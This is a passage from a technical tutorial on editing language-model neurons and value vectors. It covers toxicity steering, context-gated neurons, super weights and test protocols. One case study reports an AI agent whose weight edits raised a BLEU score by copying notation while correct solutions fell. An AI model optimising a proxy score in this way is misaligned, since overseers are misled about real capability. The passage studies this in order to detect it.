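Editing a value vector cannot exactly reproduce the effect of fixing the coefficient at 3, because a fixed coefficient acts even when the neuron is inactive. A bias, a constant that a layer adds at every token, could have the same effect, but Syed points out that Qwen3.5-0.8B has no bias terms. The nearest substitute is a neuron whose coefficient hardly varies. Skianis and Likas used one for the version of their edit without a trigger. Their script finds the neuron with the most constant coefficient, divides the desired vector by that neuron's average coefficient, and adds the result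 to the neuron's value vector. This adds roughly the desired vector to the layer's output at every token.

### Turning up ten "safe" vectors in GPT-2

Geva and colleagues tested whether holding a few coefficients at fixed values could make GPT-2 less toxic. They strengthened harmless vectors instead of weakening toxic ones because tokens apparently lose first place in the model's ranking when other tokens overtake them, and seldom because neurons push them down. On average, the ten most active neurons in a layer each added 1.3 to the logit of a token taking first place, and still added 0.1 to the logit of a token losing it.

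The researchers searched the top 30 tokens of each value vector for words such as "safe" and "peace" and picked ten vectors with coherent lists. One promotes "thank" and "apologies", another "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and another "transparency" and "accountability". The search took less than five minutes, and they did not try to improve the selection. All ten vectors are in layers 14 to 23 of the 24-layer GPT-2 and make up about 0.01% of its value vectors.

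They fixed all ten coefficients at 3, which is high for this model. If a vector gives "thank" a static score of 0.5, a coefficient of 3 multiplies that token's weight by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, before later layers add their own changes.

For comparison, they also tried a set of vectors that needed no human judgement. They had Perspective API, an automatic toxicity grader, score each vector's top 30 tokens, and drew ten vectors at random from those with a score below 0.1. Two existing methods served as baselines:

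- Self-debiasing adds a text to the prompt that encourages toxic output, checks which tokens become more likely as a result, and lowers the probability of those tokens in the real answer.
- A word filter sets the logit of any token that would complete a banned word to minus infinity.

The test used 1,225 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 20 tokens, and Perspective API scored the continuations on six attributes. A score above 0.5 counted as toxic.

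| Method | Toxic | Threat | Identity attack | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged GPT-2 | 58.5% | 16.4% | 16.8% | 21.7 |
| Ten hand-picked vectors | 30.8% | 6.0% | 8.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten automatically picked vectors | 52.7% | 13.3% | 15.3% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 7.8% | 8.4% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | 16.3% | 14.7% | Not reported |

The hand-picked vectors cut toxic completions by 47%, more than either baseline. They also lowered the other five attributes by 40% to 63%. The word filter made almost no difference to threats, presumably because people can make threats in ordinary words.

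The automatically picked vectors did much worse, even though the same grader chose the vectors and scored the results. Geva and colleagues conclude that promoting words related to safety works better than promoting words that are merely harmless. The gap also suggests that turning up ten arbitrary neurons would not have had the same effect. But the comparison is an imperfect control because the random draw could take vectors from any layer.

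The hand-picked vectors also raised perplexity the most, by 3.6, compared with 2.2 for self-debiasing. At a weaker setting, they might have matched self-debiasing on perplexity but lost some of their advantage on toxicity, so the table does not show which method is better at equal perplexity.

This 2022 result comes from a small 2019 model that had no safety training. It shows that ten neurons can shift the tone of such a model, but gives little idea of how far they would shift a current chat model. Geva and colleagues warn that the method makes toxic text less likely but does not eliminate it, and that the information behind that text stays in the weights.

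### Building a neuron that writes in one context

A fixed coefficient applies in every context, and a stored edit applies wherever the neuron's old key fires. To control the context as well, one has to rewrite the key. In a gated layer, this means replacing one neuron's gate vector, input vector and value vector. The gate and input vectors are rows of the matrices that many models call gate_proj and up_proj. Skianis and Likas describe a construction that makes a neuron add a chosen vector v when the layer's input x matches a chosen context direction k.

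The construction sets both key-side vectors to αk, where α is a positive number. The neuron's coefficient is then

m = silu(αk · x) × (αk · x), where silu(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z))

Silu is another name for the Swish function. The stored value vector becomes

v / (α × silu(α))

When k · x = 1, the neuron's coefficient is α × silu(α). Dividing v by the same amount cancels this coefficient, so the neuron writes exactly v.

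With α = 4, silu(α) is about 3.93 and α × silu(α) is about 15.7, so the value vector is v / 15.7. If k · x = 1, both matches are 4, the coefficient is 4 × 3.93, or about 15.7, and the neuron writes v. If k · x = 0.1, both matches are 0.4 and silu(0.4) is about 0.24. The coefficient is then 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.096, and the neuron writes 0.096 / 15.7, or about 0.6%, of v.

| Match with the context, k · x | Coefficient | Share of v written |
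|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.0 | 407% |
| 1 | 15.7 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.6% |
| −1 | 0.29 | 1.8% |

Most of the selectivity comes from multiplying the match by itself, which turns 0.1 into 0.01. With a match of 0.1, a ReLU neuron with a single key vector and no bias would write 10% of v. Raising α barely changes the result for weak positive matches and mainly affects negative ones. At k · x = −1, the neuron writes 37% of v with α = 1, 1.8% with α = 4 and 0.7% with α = 5, the value Skianis and Likas used in their scripted version.

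The same squaring makes the neuron sensitive to errors in k. An unrelated text with a match of 0.5 still receives a quarter of v, and an input with a match of 2 receives four times v. The edit therefore depends on finding a k that gives a match near 1 in the wanted context and near 0 elsewhere.

Skianis and Likas's script finds k and v from a small sample. Its purpose is to make a model do a task, such as naming opposites, without examples in the prompt. It works in five steps:

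1. Run the model on 16 prompts without examples, on the same 16 with the other 15 solved items as examples, and on eight ordinary English sentences.
2. Take the average difference that the examples make to the residual stream at the last token. This difference, multiplied by 1 or 1.3, is v.
3. Fit k with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, so that it separates the last token of the task prompts from all other positions and from the ordinary sentences.
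4. Find the quietest neuron in the layer, the one with the smallest average output, |m| × ‖v‖, where v here is the neuron's old value vector.
5. Replace that neuron's three vectors.

The fourth step matters because the edit destroys whatever the neuron did before. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 4,864 neurons per layer, the whole edit changes three vectors of 896 numbers, or 2,688 weights. A second neuron in the next layer can correct the difference the first one leaves. Frontier models that edited the same network by their own reasoning often wrote such neurons too, with accuracy close to that of fine-tuning.

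### Choosing the direction and the strength

The best record of how strength affects an edit is in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026). They asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics and published its full logs. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs Astra's search from those logs.

GPT-6 Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that went round in circles. It ran both kinds through the model, averaged the residual stream over each, and took the difference as a loop direction, u, of length 1. It then changed value vectors in layers 15 and 19 according to

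vⱼ ← vⱼ − λ(u · vⱼ)u

The product u · vⱼ measures how much a value vector writes along the loop direction. A strength of λ = 1 removes that component and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A strength above 1 reverses the component's sign, so with λ = 6, a vector that wrote 0.1 along u writes −0.5.

GPT-6 Astra tried several strengths, each on a fresh batch of training problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Problems solved |
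|---|---|
| None | About 9% |
| All value vectors, λ = 1 | 33% |
| All value vectors, λ = 2 | 43% |
| All value vectors, λ = 3 | 48% |
| 64 value vectors per layer, λ = 6 | 55% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |

Removing the loop direction gave about half of the final gain, and pushing against it gave the rest. The random direction did almost nothing, so the improvement depended on which direction was edited. Neighbouring rows of the table are harder to compare, since scores can vary by a few points between batches of problems. The last edit also changed both the strength and the number of vectors, so its score does not show which change helped.

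A stronger edit is not always better. Syed's edits to the same model scored 46.7% on MATH-500 at half strength and 45.6% to 45.7% at full strength. One way to limit the strength is to decide beforehand how much general damage is acceptable. Lee and colleagues scaled each vector they subtracted until perplexity was close to that of a model after preference training, which also let them compare different vectors at similar perplexity.

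The texts used to compute a direction can also matter. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that the short invented texts gave a substantially more effective direction than the model's own answers. Barry found a smaller difference. With eight edited vectors per layer, the direction from the invented texts reached 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 47.8% for one from the model's own answers. On instruction following, the direction from the model's own answers was slightly ahead, by 60.4% to 59.7%. The two texts in each invented pair differ in little except the repetition, so the average difference between them may isolate repetition better.

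Anyone who chooses a strength by trial and error also needs separate problems for the final test. In Hu and colleagues' 9B model, the reversed vector gained 29.69 percentage points on the development problems but lost 0.35 points on the test.

### How many vectors to change

Each of the two edited layers in Qwen3.5-0.8B has 3,584 value vectors. GPT-6 Astra ranked them by contribution, meaning how much each one added along the loop direction on looping text, and kept the top 64 in each layer.

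Barry found that eight vectors per layer were enough. Every edited vector changes by some multiple of u, so the edit consists of the direction and one number, cⱼ, for each vector. At a token where the neurons have coefficients mⱼ, the edit adds

(c₁m₁ + c₂m₂ + … + cₙmₙ)u

to the residual stream. A good edit makes this sum strongly negative on looping tokens and close to zero on productive ones. Because the sum is linear in the numbers cⱼ, finding them is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem with a linear goal and linear constraints. Barry looked for the numbers with the smallest total size that met one condition for each token:

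- on a looping token, the sum is at most −δ
- on a productive token, the sum lies between −ε and ε

Here δ is the smallest acceptable push and ε is the largest acceptable side effect. No set of numbers met every condition, so each violation added a penalty instead. Minimising the total size tends to make most of the numbers exactly zero, so solving the problem selects the vectors and sets their strengths at the same time. Barry kept the eight vectors with the largest effect in each layer and solved the problem again with only those.

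| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K (school mathematics) | MATH-500 | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 22.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 64 vectors per layer | 130,188 | 68.2% | 50.9% | 61.9% |
| Linear program, 8 vectors per layer | 16,291 | 69.6% | 51.7% | 59.7% |

GPT-6 Astra had taken 15 minutes to find the direction and about eight hours to choose vectors and strengths. Each run of the linear program took about a minute. The result suggests that most of the 64 vectors were redundant once the rest had well-chosen strengths, at least for this fault in this model.

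Hu and colleagues' three independent searches on mathematics also show that editing more value vectors does not guarantee a larger gain. Each search produced an edit to the last layer of Qwen3.5-0.8B. The edit to a single value vector changed 1,023 weights and gained 29.45 percentage points. Two rank-one edits spread over the whole matrix changed about 1.0 million and 2.0 million weights and gained 5.00 and 27.30 points, respectively. The edits also differed in direction and strength, so the comparison does not prove that editing fewer vectors is better.

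A sensible procedure is to start with the vectors that contribute most to the unwanted behaviour, then repeatedly halve the number edited until the effect drops, readjusting the strength each time. With fewer vectors, each needs a larger change, so the edit depends more on when those neurons fire.

### Which layer suits which direction

The edits are at different depths in the network. Geva and colleagues' ten vectors lie in the upper half of GPT-2, the loop edit used two layers past the middle, and the doubt-word edit used the last layer. Skianis and Likas's script tries only layers in the middle half.

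This variation comes partly from how each direction was made. A direction built from output embeddings has a clear meaning near the output, where few or no later layers can alter its effect. A direction measured in the residual stream applies mainly to the layer where the researcher measured it, although nearby layers may share it. So it is reasonable to write an embedding-based direction into a late layer, and a measured direction into or near its own layer. This is only a rule of thumb, to be tested with trial edits in several layers.

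### Suppressing the unwanted or promoting the wanted

Suppression is the more natural choice for removing a behaviour, but any other neurons that promote the behaviour will still do so after the vector is zeroed. Reversing the vector or promoting an alternative can also outweigh their contributions, which probably explains why strengths above 1 worked better against the loops.

The two approaches also differ in what replaces the old output. After suppression, the model outputs its next most likely token. When Lee and colleagues subtracted a vector that promotes swear words, GPT-2 Medium continued "Holy" with "Cow". Promotion lets the researcher choose the replacement, but the chosen words may not suit the context. A model with ten permanently active "safe" neurons is more likely to produce words like "thank" and "peaceful" even in a recipe.

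Reversal causes a similar problem whenever the neuron fires for some other reason, because the neuron now writes the opposite of what later layers were trained to use. The larger the push, the more selective the neuron's key has to be. For a neuron that fires in many contexts, removing only the unwanted direction with λ = 1 is the more cautious edit, since it leaves everything else the neuron writes unchanged.

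### Keeping an edit reversible

An edit to stored weights needs a record because, unlike a change made in running code, it persists after the program stops. The safest approach is to leave the original weight file untouched and save the edited model separately, as Hu and colleagues did.

A small patch file can do the same job with much less storage. It needs the exact model version, the matrix name, the neuron number, and the old and new vectors. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, a value vector holds 1,024 numbers of two bytes each, so the old and new copies take about four kilobytes together. For a context-gated neuron, the file also needs the old gate and input vectors. If an edit changes 64 vectors in a layer along the same direction, the file can store the changes as one direction and 64 strengths, which takes 1,088 numbers instead of 65,536.

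The file has to include the old vectors because subtracting the change may not restore them. Many models store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only two to three significant digits. If an edit adds 1 to a weight of 0.001, the result is rounded to 1, and subtracting 1 then gives 0 instead of 0.001. Scaling can't restore a vector that was set to zero either. Multiplying by −1, 2 or −32 is normally reversible because it changes only the sign and exponent of each number.

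Rounding can also erase part of an edit. GPT-6 Astra calculated its changes in a more precise format before saving them in bfloat16. In one of the edits spread over the whole matrix, the calculation changed about 3.7 million weights, but only 1.0 million were different in the saved file because the other changes were too small for bfloat16 to record. The edit to a single value vector lost the change to one of its 1,024 weights.

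It is therefore best to test the saved file rather than the version still in memory. Comparing that file with the original, number by number, shows how much of the edit survived. After an undo, the same comparison should show no differences.

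## Side effects and how to test for them

An edit can survive rounding and match its patch file exactly but still do the wrong thing. It may change unrelated text or barely change the target behaviour. The neuron may also fire in other contexts, or push in the opposite direction when it seems inactive, and other neurons may write the same signal. In rare cases, the edited vector contains a number that the whole model depends on.

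### Neurons that serve several concepts

A change to a value vector takes effect wherever the neuron fires, and many neurons fire on more than one kind of text. Researchers often judge a neuron by the passages that activate it most strongly, which makes it look more specialised than it is.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, scored neurons in Gemma 3 4B by how distinctive the passages that activate them are. On their strongest activations, neurons scored about as well as the features of a transcoder, a separate network trained to imitate an MLP layer with sparse, readable features. Their scores dropped noticeably when the passages came from their whole range of activation. The broader activations formed several coherent clusters. Editing a neuron's value vector affects the model's behavior on all of those clusters, by an amount that depends on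 the neuron's coefficient.

Often no single neuron is specific to a narrow concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases from web text and found neurons that almost perfectly separated text with each phrase from text without it. But when they checked the passage that activated each selected neuron most, the neuron was responding to the phrase in close to 0% of cases, compared with 75.6% for transcoder features. A neuron can therefore do very well in a test built around one phrase and still respond most strongly to other text, where an edit aimed at the phrase would have its largest effect.

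Switching off shared neurons can also affect what a model knows. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched two Llama-2 models for neurons tied to one relation, such as a company and its chief executive. They counted outputs of all three MLP matrices as neurons, so some of these are not hidden units. For each of 12 relations, they switched off the 3,000 highest-ranked neurons. For most relations, accuracy fell on facts about people and things not used in the search. Switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference.

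Switching off the neurons for one relation also damaged answers about other relations. The neurons for a person's occupation and those for a person's position in a sport overlapped by 297, although the two sets of facts had hardly any people in common. Switching off the neurons for which sport someone plays strongly affected answers about playing positions, but not the other way round. Switching off the neurons for a star's constellation hurt answers about which continent a landmark is on. Some answers improved instead, mostly in the smaller model. A large overlap between two sets of neurons did not reliably mean strong interference, so counting shared neurons can't replace measuring the effect.

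### What a neuron writes when it is off

A neuron that looks inactive can have a slightly negative coefficient, as in the Countdown model. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, dips to about −0.17 for slightly negative inputs, and Swish dips to about −0.28.

If the neuron in the two-token model uses GELU instead of ReLU, its coefficient can be negative. When the coefficient is −0.17 and the two tokens' logits are otherwise equal, the neuron adds −0.17 × (−1, 1), or (0.17, −0.17), to the logits. This lowers the probability of B to 0.42. Setting the value vector to zero brings it back to 0.50.

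| Coefficient | Probability of B before the edit | Probability of B after zeroing the vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.17 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Zeroing the vector makes B less likely where the neuron fires and more likely where its activation is slightly negative. If B were an insult, the edit would make it slightly more likely in some ordinary text.

In a gated layer, the negative coefficients can be as large as the positive ones. As Gerstner and Schütze explain, the sign depends on both vectors on the key side:

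| Gate match, x · g | Input match, x · k | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8.6 |
| 3 | −3 | −8.6 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.81 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.04 |

Only a strongly negative gate match really switches the neuron off. A weakly negative one reverses the neuron's usual response.

When the coefficient is negative, an edit that subtracts a direction from the value vector strengthens the direction it was meant to remove.

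The contexts with large negative coefficients may have little in common with those that have large positive ones. When the gate match is well above zero, Swish returns almost the same number, and the coefficient is roughly a product:

m ≈ (x · g)(x · k) = ¼[(x · (k + g))² − (x · (k − g))²]

The positive side of a gated neuron responds to the direction k + g and the negative side to k − g. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that these two directions are roughly at right angles, so they treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign. Anyone planning an edit should therefore read both the passages that activate the neuron most positively and those that activate it most negatively.

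Andrew Lee's 2025 ablations of the Countdown model suggest that the effects of small negative coefficients can add up. In each of 18 layers in the second half of the model, Lee zeroed the 50 value vectors most similar to the "solution found" direction. These 900 vectors are about 0.2% of the model's total. The model still marked its correct answer with "this works", but success-related words became less probable in vocabulary projections of the residual stream in the middle layers. At layer 26, the probability of "SUCCESS" fell from 0.73 to 0.38. Zeroing more such vectors made little further difference.

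Lee then also zeroed the 50 vectors per layer most similar to "not found". Many of the success words disappeared from the middle layers, even though the newly removed vectors promote words of failure. Just before the last MLP layer, the probability of "this" was only 0.15, down from 0.97 without the edit, while that of "not" was 0.08. "This" became the clear choice only in the last layer. Lee attributes this result to the negative coefficients of the inactive "not found" neurons. The combined edit was also twice as large, and Lee did not compare it with zeroing 1,800 random vectors, so size may account for part of the effect.

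### Other neurons that carry the same signal

An edit can also do too little, as when the verdict in the Countdown model survived both ablations. Several neurons may already write the same direction before the edit, and later parts of the network may compensate for what it removes.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how attention layers can compensate for one another. When the researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another had a larger effect on the answer than before. MLP neurons can compensate too. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), when the researchers switched off single attention heads in small Pythia models, roughly 40% of the neurons in the last MLP layer changed their direct effect on the output. In one example, 1,000 neurons accounted for about half of the total change.

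One cause of this compensation is that some neurons normally erase part of what earlier layers write. If the earlier layers write less, these neurons have less to erase, and the final output changes less than expected. Both studies removed attention components, so they don't show how strongly a model compensates for an edited value vector. But these erasing neurons respond to the residual stream regardless of which component wrote to it, so they may compensate for that kind of edit too.

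Liu and colleagues saw redundancy within the MLP layers. Switching off 3,000 neurons reduced accuracy on a relation but almost never brought it to zero, and switching off more made the model lose more facts. In pruning experiments, Koltcov and colleagues showed how much spare capacity a model can have. They tasked an AI agent with removing as many MLP neurons as possible from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct without lowering its score on differential equations. One run removed 15% of the neurons and another 12.5%, and the two sets had only 86 neurons in common. Both pruned models solved 84% to 86% of the second-order equations used during development, compared with 88% for the original.

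The model can work without either set of neurons alone, but it may fail without both. An edit may look harmless only because other neurons compensate for it, and a later edit may remove those neurons. The tests are therefore worth repeating after each edit, especially since a long series of fact edits can make the model collapse.

### Numbers a model cannot do without

Redundancy has exceptions. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight to zero in a down-projection of Llama-7B. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and zeroed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger, accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

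OLMo-1B also has such a number, entry 1,764 of the value vector of neuron 1,710 in the model's second layer. Zeroing it raised perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text from 17.4 to 2,884, so the model went from choosing among roughly 17 equally likely tokens to choosing among almost 3,000. The edited model continued "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean", over and over.

Yu and colleagues call these numbers super weights. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an already large coefficient and creates an extreme value in one entry of the residual stream. That value persists through all later layers, whatever the prompt. Deleting the super weight shifts the model's probability towards very common words and punctuation. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, its top choice was "the", at 9.0%. Restoring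 only the extreme value recovered about 42% of the lost quality, so the super weight also affects the model in other ways.

One pass through the model is enough to find candidates. Yu and colleagues record the coefficients that enter each down-projection and the numbers that come out. If entry j of the output is extremely large and neuron k has an extremely large coefficient in the same layer, then

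outputⱼ ≈ mₖ × Wⱼₖ

and Wⱼₖ is the likely super weight. Here, k identifies the value vector and j the entry within it. They remove the weight and repeat the search until the extreme values have mostly gone. The models they list have between one and six.

A weight's size alone does not show that it is critical. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published super weights in five models, which severely damaged all of them. In five other models, they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down-projections, and almost nothing changed.

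| Model | What they zeroed | Perplexity | Accuracy on ARC-Easy (school science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Two super weights | 13.1 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | Two super weights | 9.6 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | Six super weights | 9.5 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | The two largest weights | 12.0 → 12.0 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | The two largest weights | 12.2 → 12.2 | 76.8% → 76.8% |

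The second group of models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses. The OLMo-7B result also shows how a multiple-choice test can understate damage. The model's perplexity had risen more than 4,000-fold, but it still answered most questions correctly because it only had to rank four given options.

Adjusting critical weights can be as harmful as deleting them. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 highest-ranked weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 25.3%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy rose to 64.2% in a single run that instead trained 4,096 random positions in the down-projections.

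Damage can also appear suddenly. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with up to 72 billion weights. They added noise to each model's input, ranked its neurons by how much they responded, and switched them off one by one until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They define a neuron broadly, counting more than a billion in the largest model. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, switching off three neurons was enough. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one of them off, 0.46 with two off, and 0.000005 with all three off.

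Other kinds of model also have critical units. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports that switching off four units in the down-projections was enough to cause collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which reads images as well as text. Switching off four random units had a negligible effect. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a very small set of pivotal components in models that route each token to a few of many separate MLPs.

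These results suggest checking a neuron's layer for extreme values before choosing the neuron, and avoiding any value vector that contains a likely super weight. They also suggest testing edits to several vectors together, not just one vector at a time, because the combination may cause a collapse that the individual tests don't reveal.

### A test protocol

No single test covers all these causes. The tests below work best with three separate sets of examples: one for finding the neurons and directions, one for choosing the strength, and one for a single final test.

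| Test | What to run | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out cases | New examples of the target task | The gain is much smaller than during development |
| Rewordings | The same requests in other words and formats | The edit works only with the original wording |
| Unrelated prompts | Ordinary requests, and text that activates the edited neurons | Answers change for no good reason |
| Capability suite | Tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following | The model loses a skill |
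| Perplexity | Ordinary text from several sources | Perplexity rises |
| Random-edit control | Random changes of the same size in the same layers | They have a similar effect |
| Prompt-only baseline | The original model with an instruction and examples | The prompt works as well as the edit |
| Metric check | A second measure of the aim, kept out of the search | The score improves but the aim does not |

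Editing a value vector causes the largest direct change where the neuron's coefficient is furthest from zero, and a random selection of unrelated prompts may miss those contexts. For a more demanding test set, researchers can run the original model on a large body of ordinary text and keep the passages with the largest positive and negative coefficients. The set should also include some passages from the middle of the range, where the neuron's other concepts may appear.

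Because perplexity is an average, it can hide a local problem. If an edit triples perplexity on 1% of the tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, overall perplexity rises by only about 1.1%. Measuring perplexity separately on the passages that activate the neuron reveals such damage. The capability suite should include tasks in which the model writes its own answer, since multiple-choice scores can stay high even when the model's free text gets much worse.

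A random-edit control has to match the real edit in the number of vectors, their layers and the size of the change. Koltcov and colleagues used two versions. One put random directions into random value vectors in the same layers, and the other put a random direction into the value vectors the agent had chosen. If the second version fails and the real edit works, the direction matters. A third version, with the real direction in random vectors, would test whether the choice of neurons also matters. Each version needs several random draws, because one draw may be unusually harmful or helpful.

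The prompt-only baseline shows whether the edit is necessary. A prompt is easier to inspect and undo, so there is little reason to use an edit that works no better.

Small differences in any of these tests may be noise. On 50 problems with a true success rate of 88%, the score has a standard deviation of about 4.6 percentage points, so one result of 84% is weak evidence of damage. Comparing both models on the same problems reduces the noise. Koltcov and colleagues resampled their test problems with replacement 5,000 times, recalculated the difference in scores each time, and used the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. If that interval includes zero, the test has not shown a difference, though one may still exist.

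Both models should also run on the same machine with the same software. When Koltcov and colleagues ran the unedited model on a second computer, only 70 of its 150 answers were identical to those from the first, even though the model always chose the most probable token. The average scores were almost the same.

### A worked test: better notation, not better mathematics

Koltcov and colleagues ran many of these checks on edits made by an AI agent. The agent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and had to raise a mathematical model's score on second-order differential equations without lowering it on two other types. The score was BLEU, which counts the short sequences of symbols an answer shares with a reference answer. The agent could change up to 131,072 weights and test its edits on the development problems up to 50 times. It never saw the problems in the two held-out sets.

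The researchers also checked whether the solutions were correct, but did not show the agent the results. A program substituted each answer into its equation and tested whether the two sides agreed at five points. The program did not use the reference answer, so a correct solution counted regardless of the form in which the model wrote it.

The agent made three independent edits, two of them to value vectors. They changed between 0.0002% and 0.0084% of the model's weights. The table gives the results for second-order equations on the development problems.

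| Change | BLEU | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 88% |
| 64 value vectors in layers 15 and 19 | 0.590 | 80% |
| Two rows of the embedding matrix | 0.571 | 84% |
| 85 value vectors in the last layer | 0.551 | 84% |
| Random vectors in layers 15 and 19 (three draws) | 0.463–0.468 | 82–86% |
| The same 64 vectors, random direction | 0.457 | 90% |
| Prompt with notation rules | 0.450 | 82% |
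| Prompt with notation rules and two examples | 0.462 | 78% |

The gains depended on the chosen directions, since random edits of the same size hardly changed BLEU. The gains also held on new problems. On the first held-out set, BLEU rose by 24% to 32% for second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 for a simpler type with polynomial solutions.

The edits changed how the model wrote its formulas but did not make it better at solving second-order equations. The edited versions solved 76% to 83% of those in the first held-out set, compared with 81% for the original, and the second set gave a similar result. The reference answers put subscripts and exponents in braces, so a constant appears as C_{1}. The original model usually wrote C_1 and lost points even when its solution was correct. After one edit, 28 of 50 polynomial answers matched the reference symbol for symbol.

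The edits passed both the held-out test and the random control, so without the correctness check they would have appeared to improve the model's mathematics. Those two tests show that an effect is real and specific, but they don't show that it is the intended one.

Strengthening the first edit made the gap between BLEU and correctness clearer. At one and a half times the edit's original strength, BLEU for second-order equations was 0.542, still above the original 0.461, but the share of correct solutions had fallen from 88% to 40%. For the third type of equation, BLEU changed with the notation of the references, even when the answers stayed the same. On the second held-out set, the three edits appeared to raise BLEU by between 0.02 and 0.09 with references in one notation, but the change was between −0.01 and 0.03 after the researchers rewrote the references in another.

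The edits did make the notation consistent, and they might be worthwhile because prompting alone worked poorly. On the first held-out set, the model did not follow the notation rules in its prompt and never wrote C_{1} in 119 answers to second-order equations. The longer instructions also lowered the share of correct solutions from 80% to between 72% and 74%.

### A gain that held up

The same agent then edited the same model to recognise emotions in short online comments, with seven labels including "neutral". The score was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each label, then averages across labels. Precision is how often the model is right when it uses a label, and recall is the share of comments belonging to that label that the model labels correctly. Unlike BLEU, macro-F1 directly measures the skill the edit was meant to improve.

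The original model performed at about chance level. Only 39% of its answers were valid labels, and it often answered "sympathetic", which was not on the list. The table shows results on the first held-out set, where guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Change | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 8.4% | 39% |
| Prompt with definitions of the labels | 0.135 | 12.0% | 46% |
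| Edit that only promotes valid labels | 0.101 | 16.7% | 100% |
| Random directions in the same seven embedding rows | 0.103 | 16.9% | 97% |
| Agent's first edit, seven embedding rows | 0.415 | 40.8% | 100% |
| Agent's second edit, value vectors in the last layer | 0.396 | 39.4% | 100% |
| Agent's third edit, seven embedding rows | 0.451 | 45.3% | 100% |

The control that only promotes valid labels doubled accuracy but hardly changed macro-F1. It didn't teach the model to tell emotions apart. Accuracy rose because guessing among valid labels is better than giving answers that can never be right. The full edits raised both measures far above this control, and on the second held-out set macro-F1 rose from 0.175 to between 0.455 and 0.476.

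The edits worked by connecting the model's answers to information it already had. For the first edit, the agent trained a linear classifier on the model's final internal state and wrote the classifier's weights into the rows of the embedding matrix that set the label logits. The second edit did something similar with 384 value vectors in the last layer, changing 341 of the 1,536 entries in each. Its gain was about as large as the others', but the random-direction control covered only the embedding rows, so the evidence that the chosen directions mattered is more direct for the first edit.

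Koltcov and colleagues also tested whether the result depended on an AI agent. They fitted a standard ridge regression and wrote it into the seven rows that the agent had chosen in its first run. This scored 0.424, within the range of the agent's three edits, so a simple procedure could make the edit once the agent had found where to intervene.

These tests covered the target tasks and, for the equations, two related types of equation. They did not measure how the edits affected ordinary conversation or other skills, but a capability suite would.

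A pruning experiment on the emotion task shows how much a single score can miss. The agent had to remove MLP neurons while preserving macro-F1, which was calculated by treating the most probable of the seven labels as the model's answer. One run removed 55% of the neurons, and macro-F1 on the first held-out set barely changed, from 0.179 to 0.178. But when the model wrote its own answers, the share that were valid labels fell from 39% to 7% after pruning.

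## Removing a concept from the weights

A score based on a model's answers is even less informative when the aim is to make the model forget something. A model that stops answering questions about Harry Potter may have lost the information (removal), or it may still hold it but no longer use it (suppression). The methods below all try to erase a whole topic, or concept. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) contrasts erasing a concept with forgetting particular training data.

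The two-token model shows why output tests cannot distinguish removal from suppression. Suppose token B is the right answer to a question about the concept, and the neuron raises B's probability from 0.50 to 0.98. Fine-tuning might change the neuron's key until its coefficient on this question is 0, while an edit might set its value vector to zero. Either change returns B's probability to 0.50, so the two models answer this question identically. If a differently worded question restores the old coefficient, B's probability rises to 0.98 again in the fine-tuned model but stays at 0.50 in the edited model.

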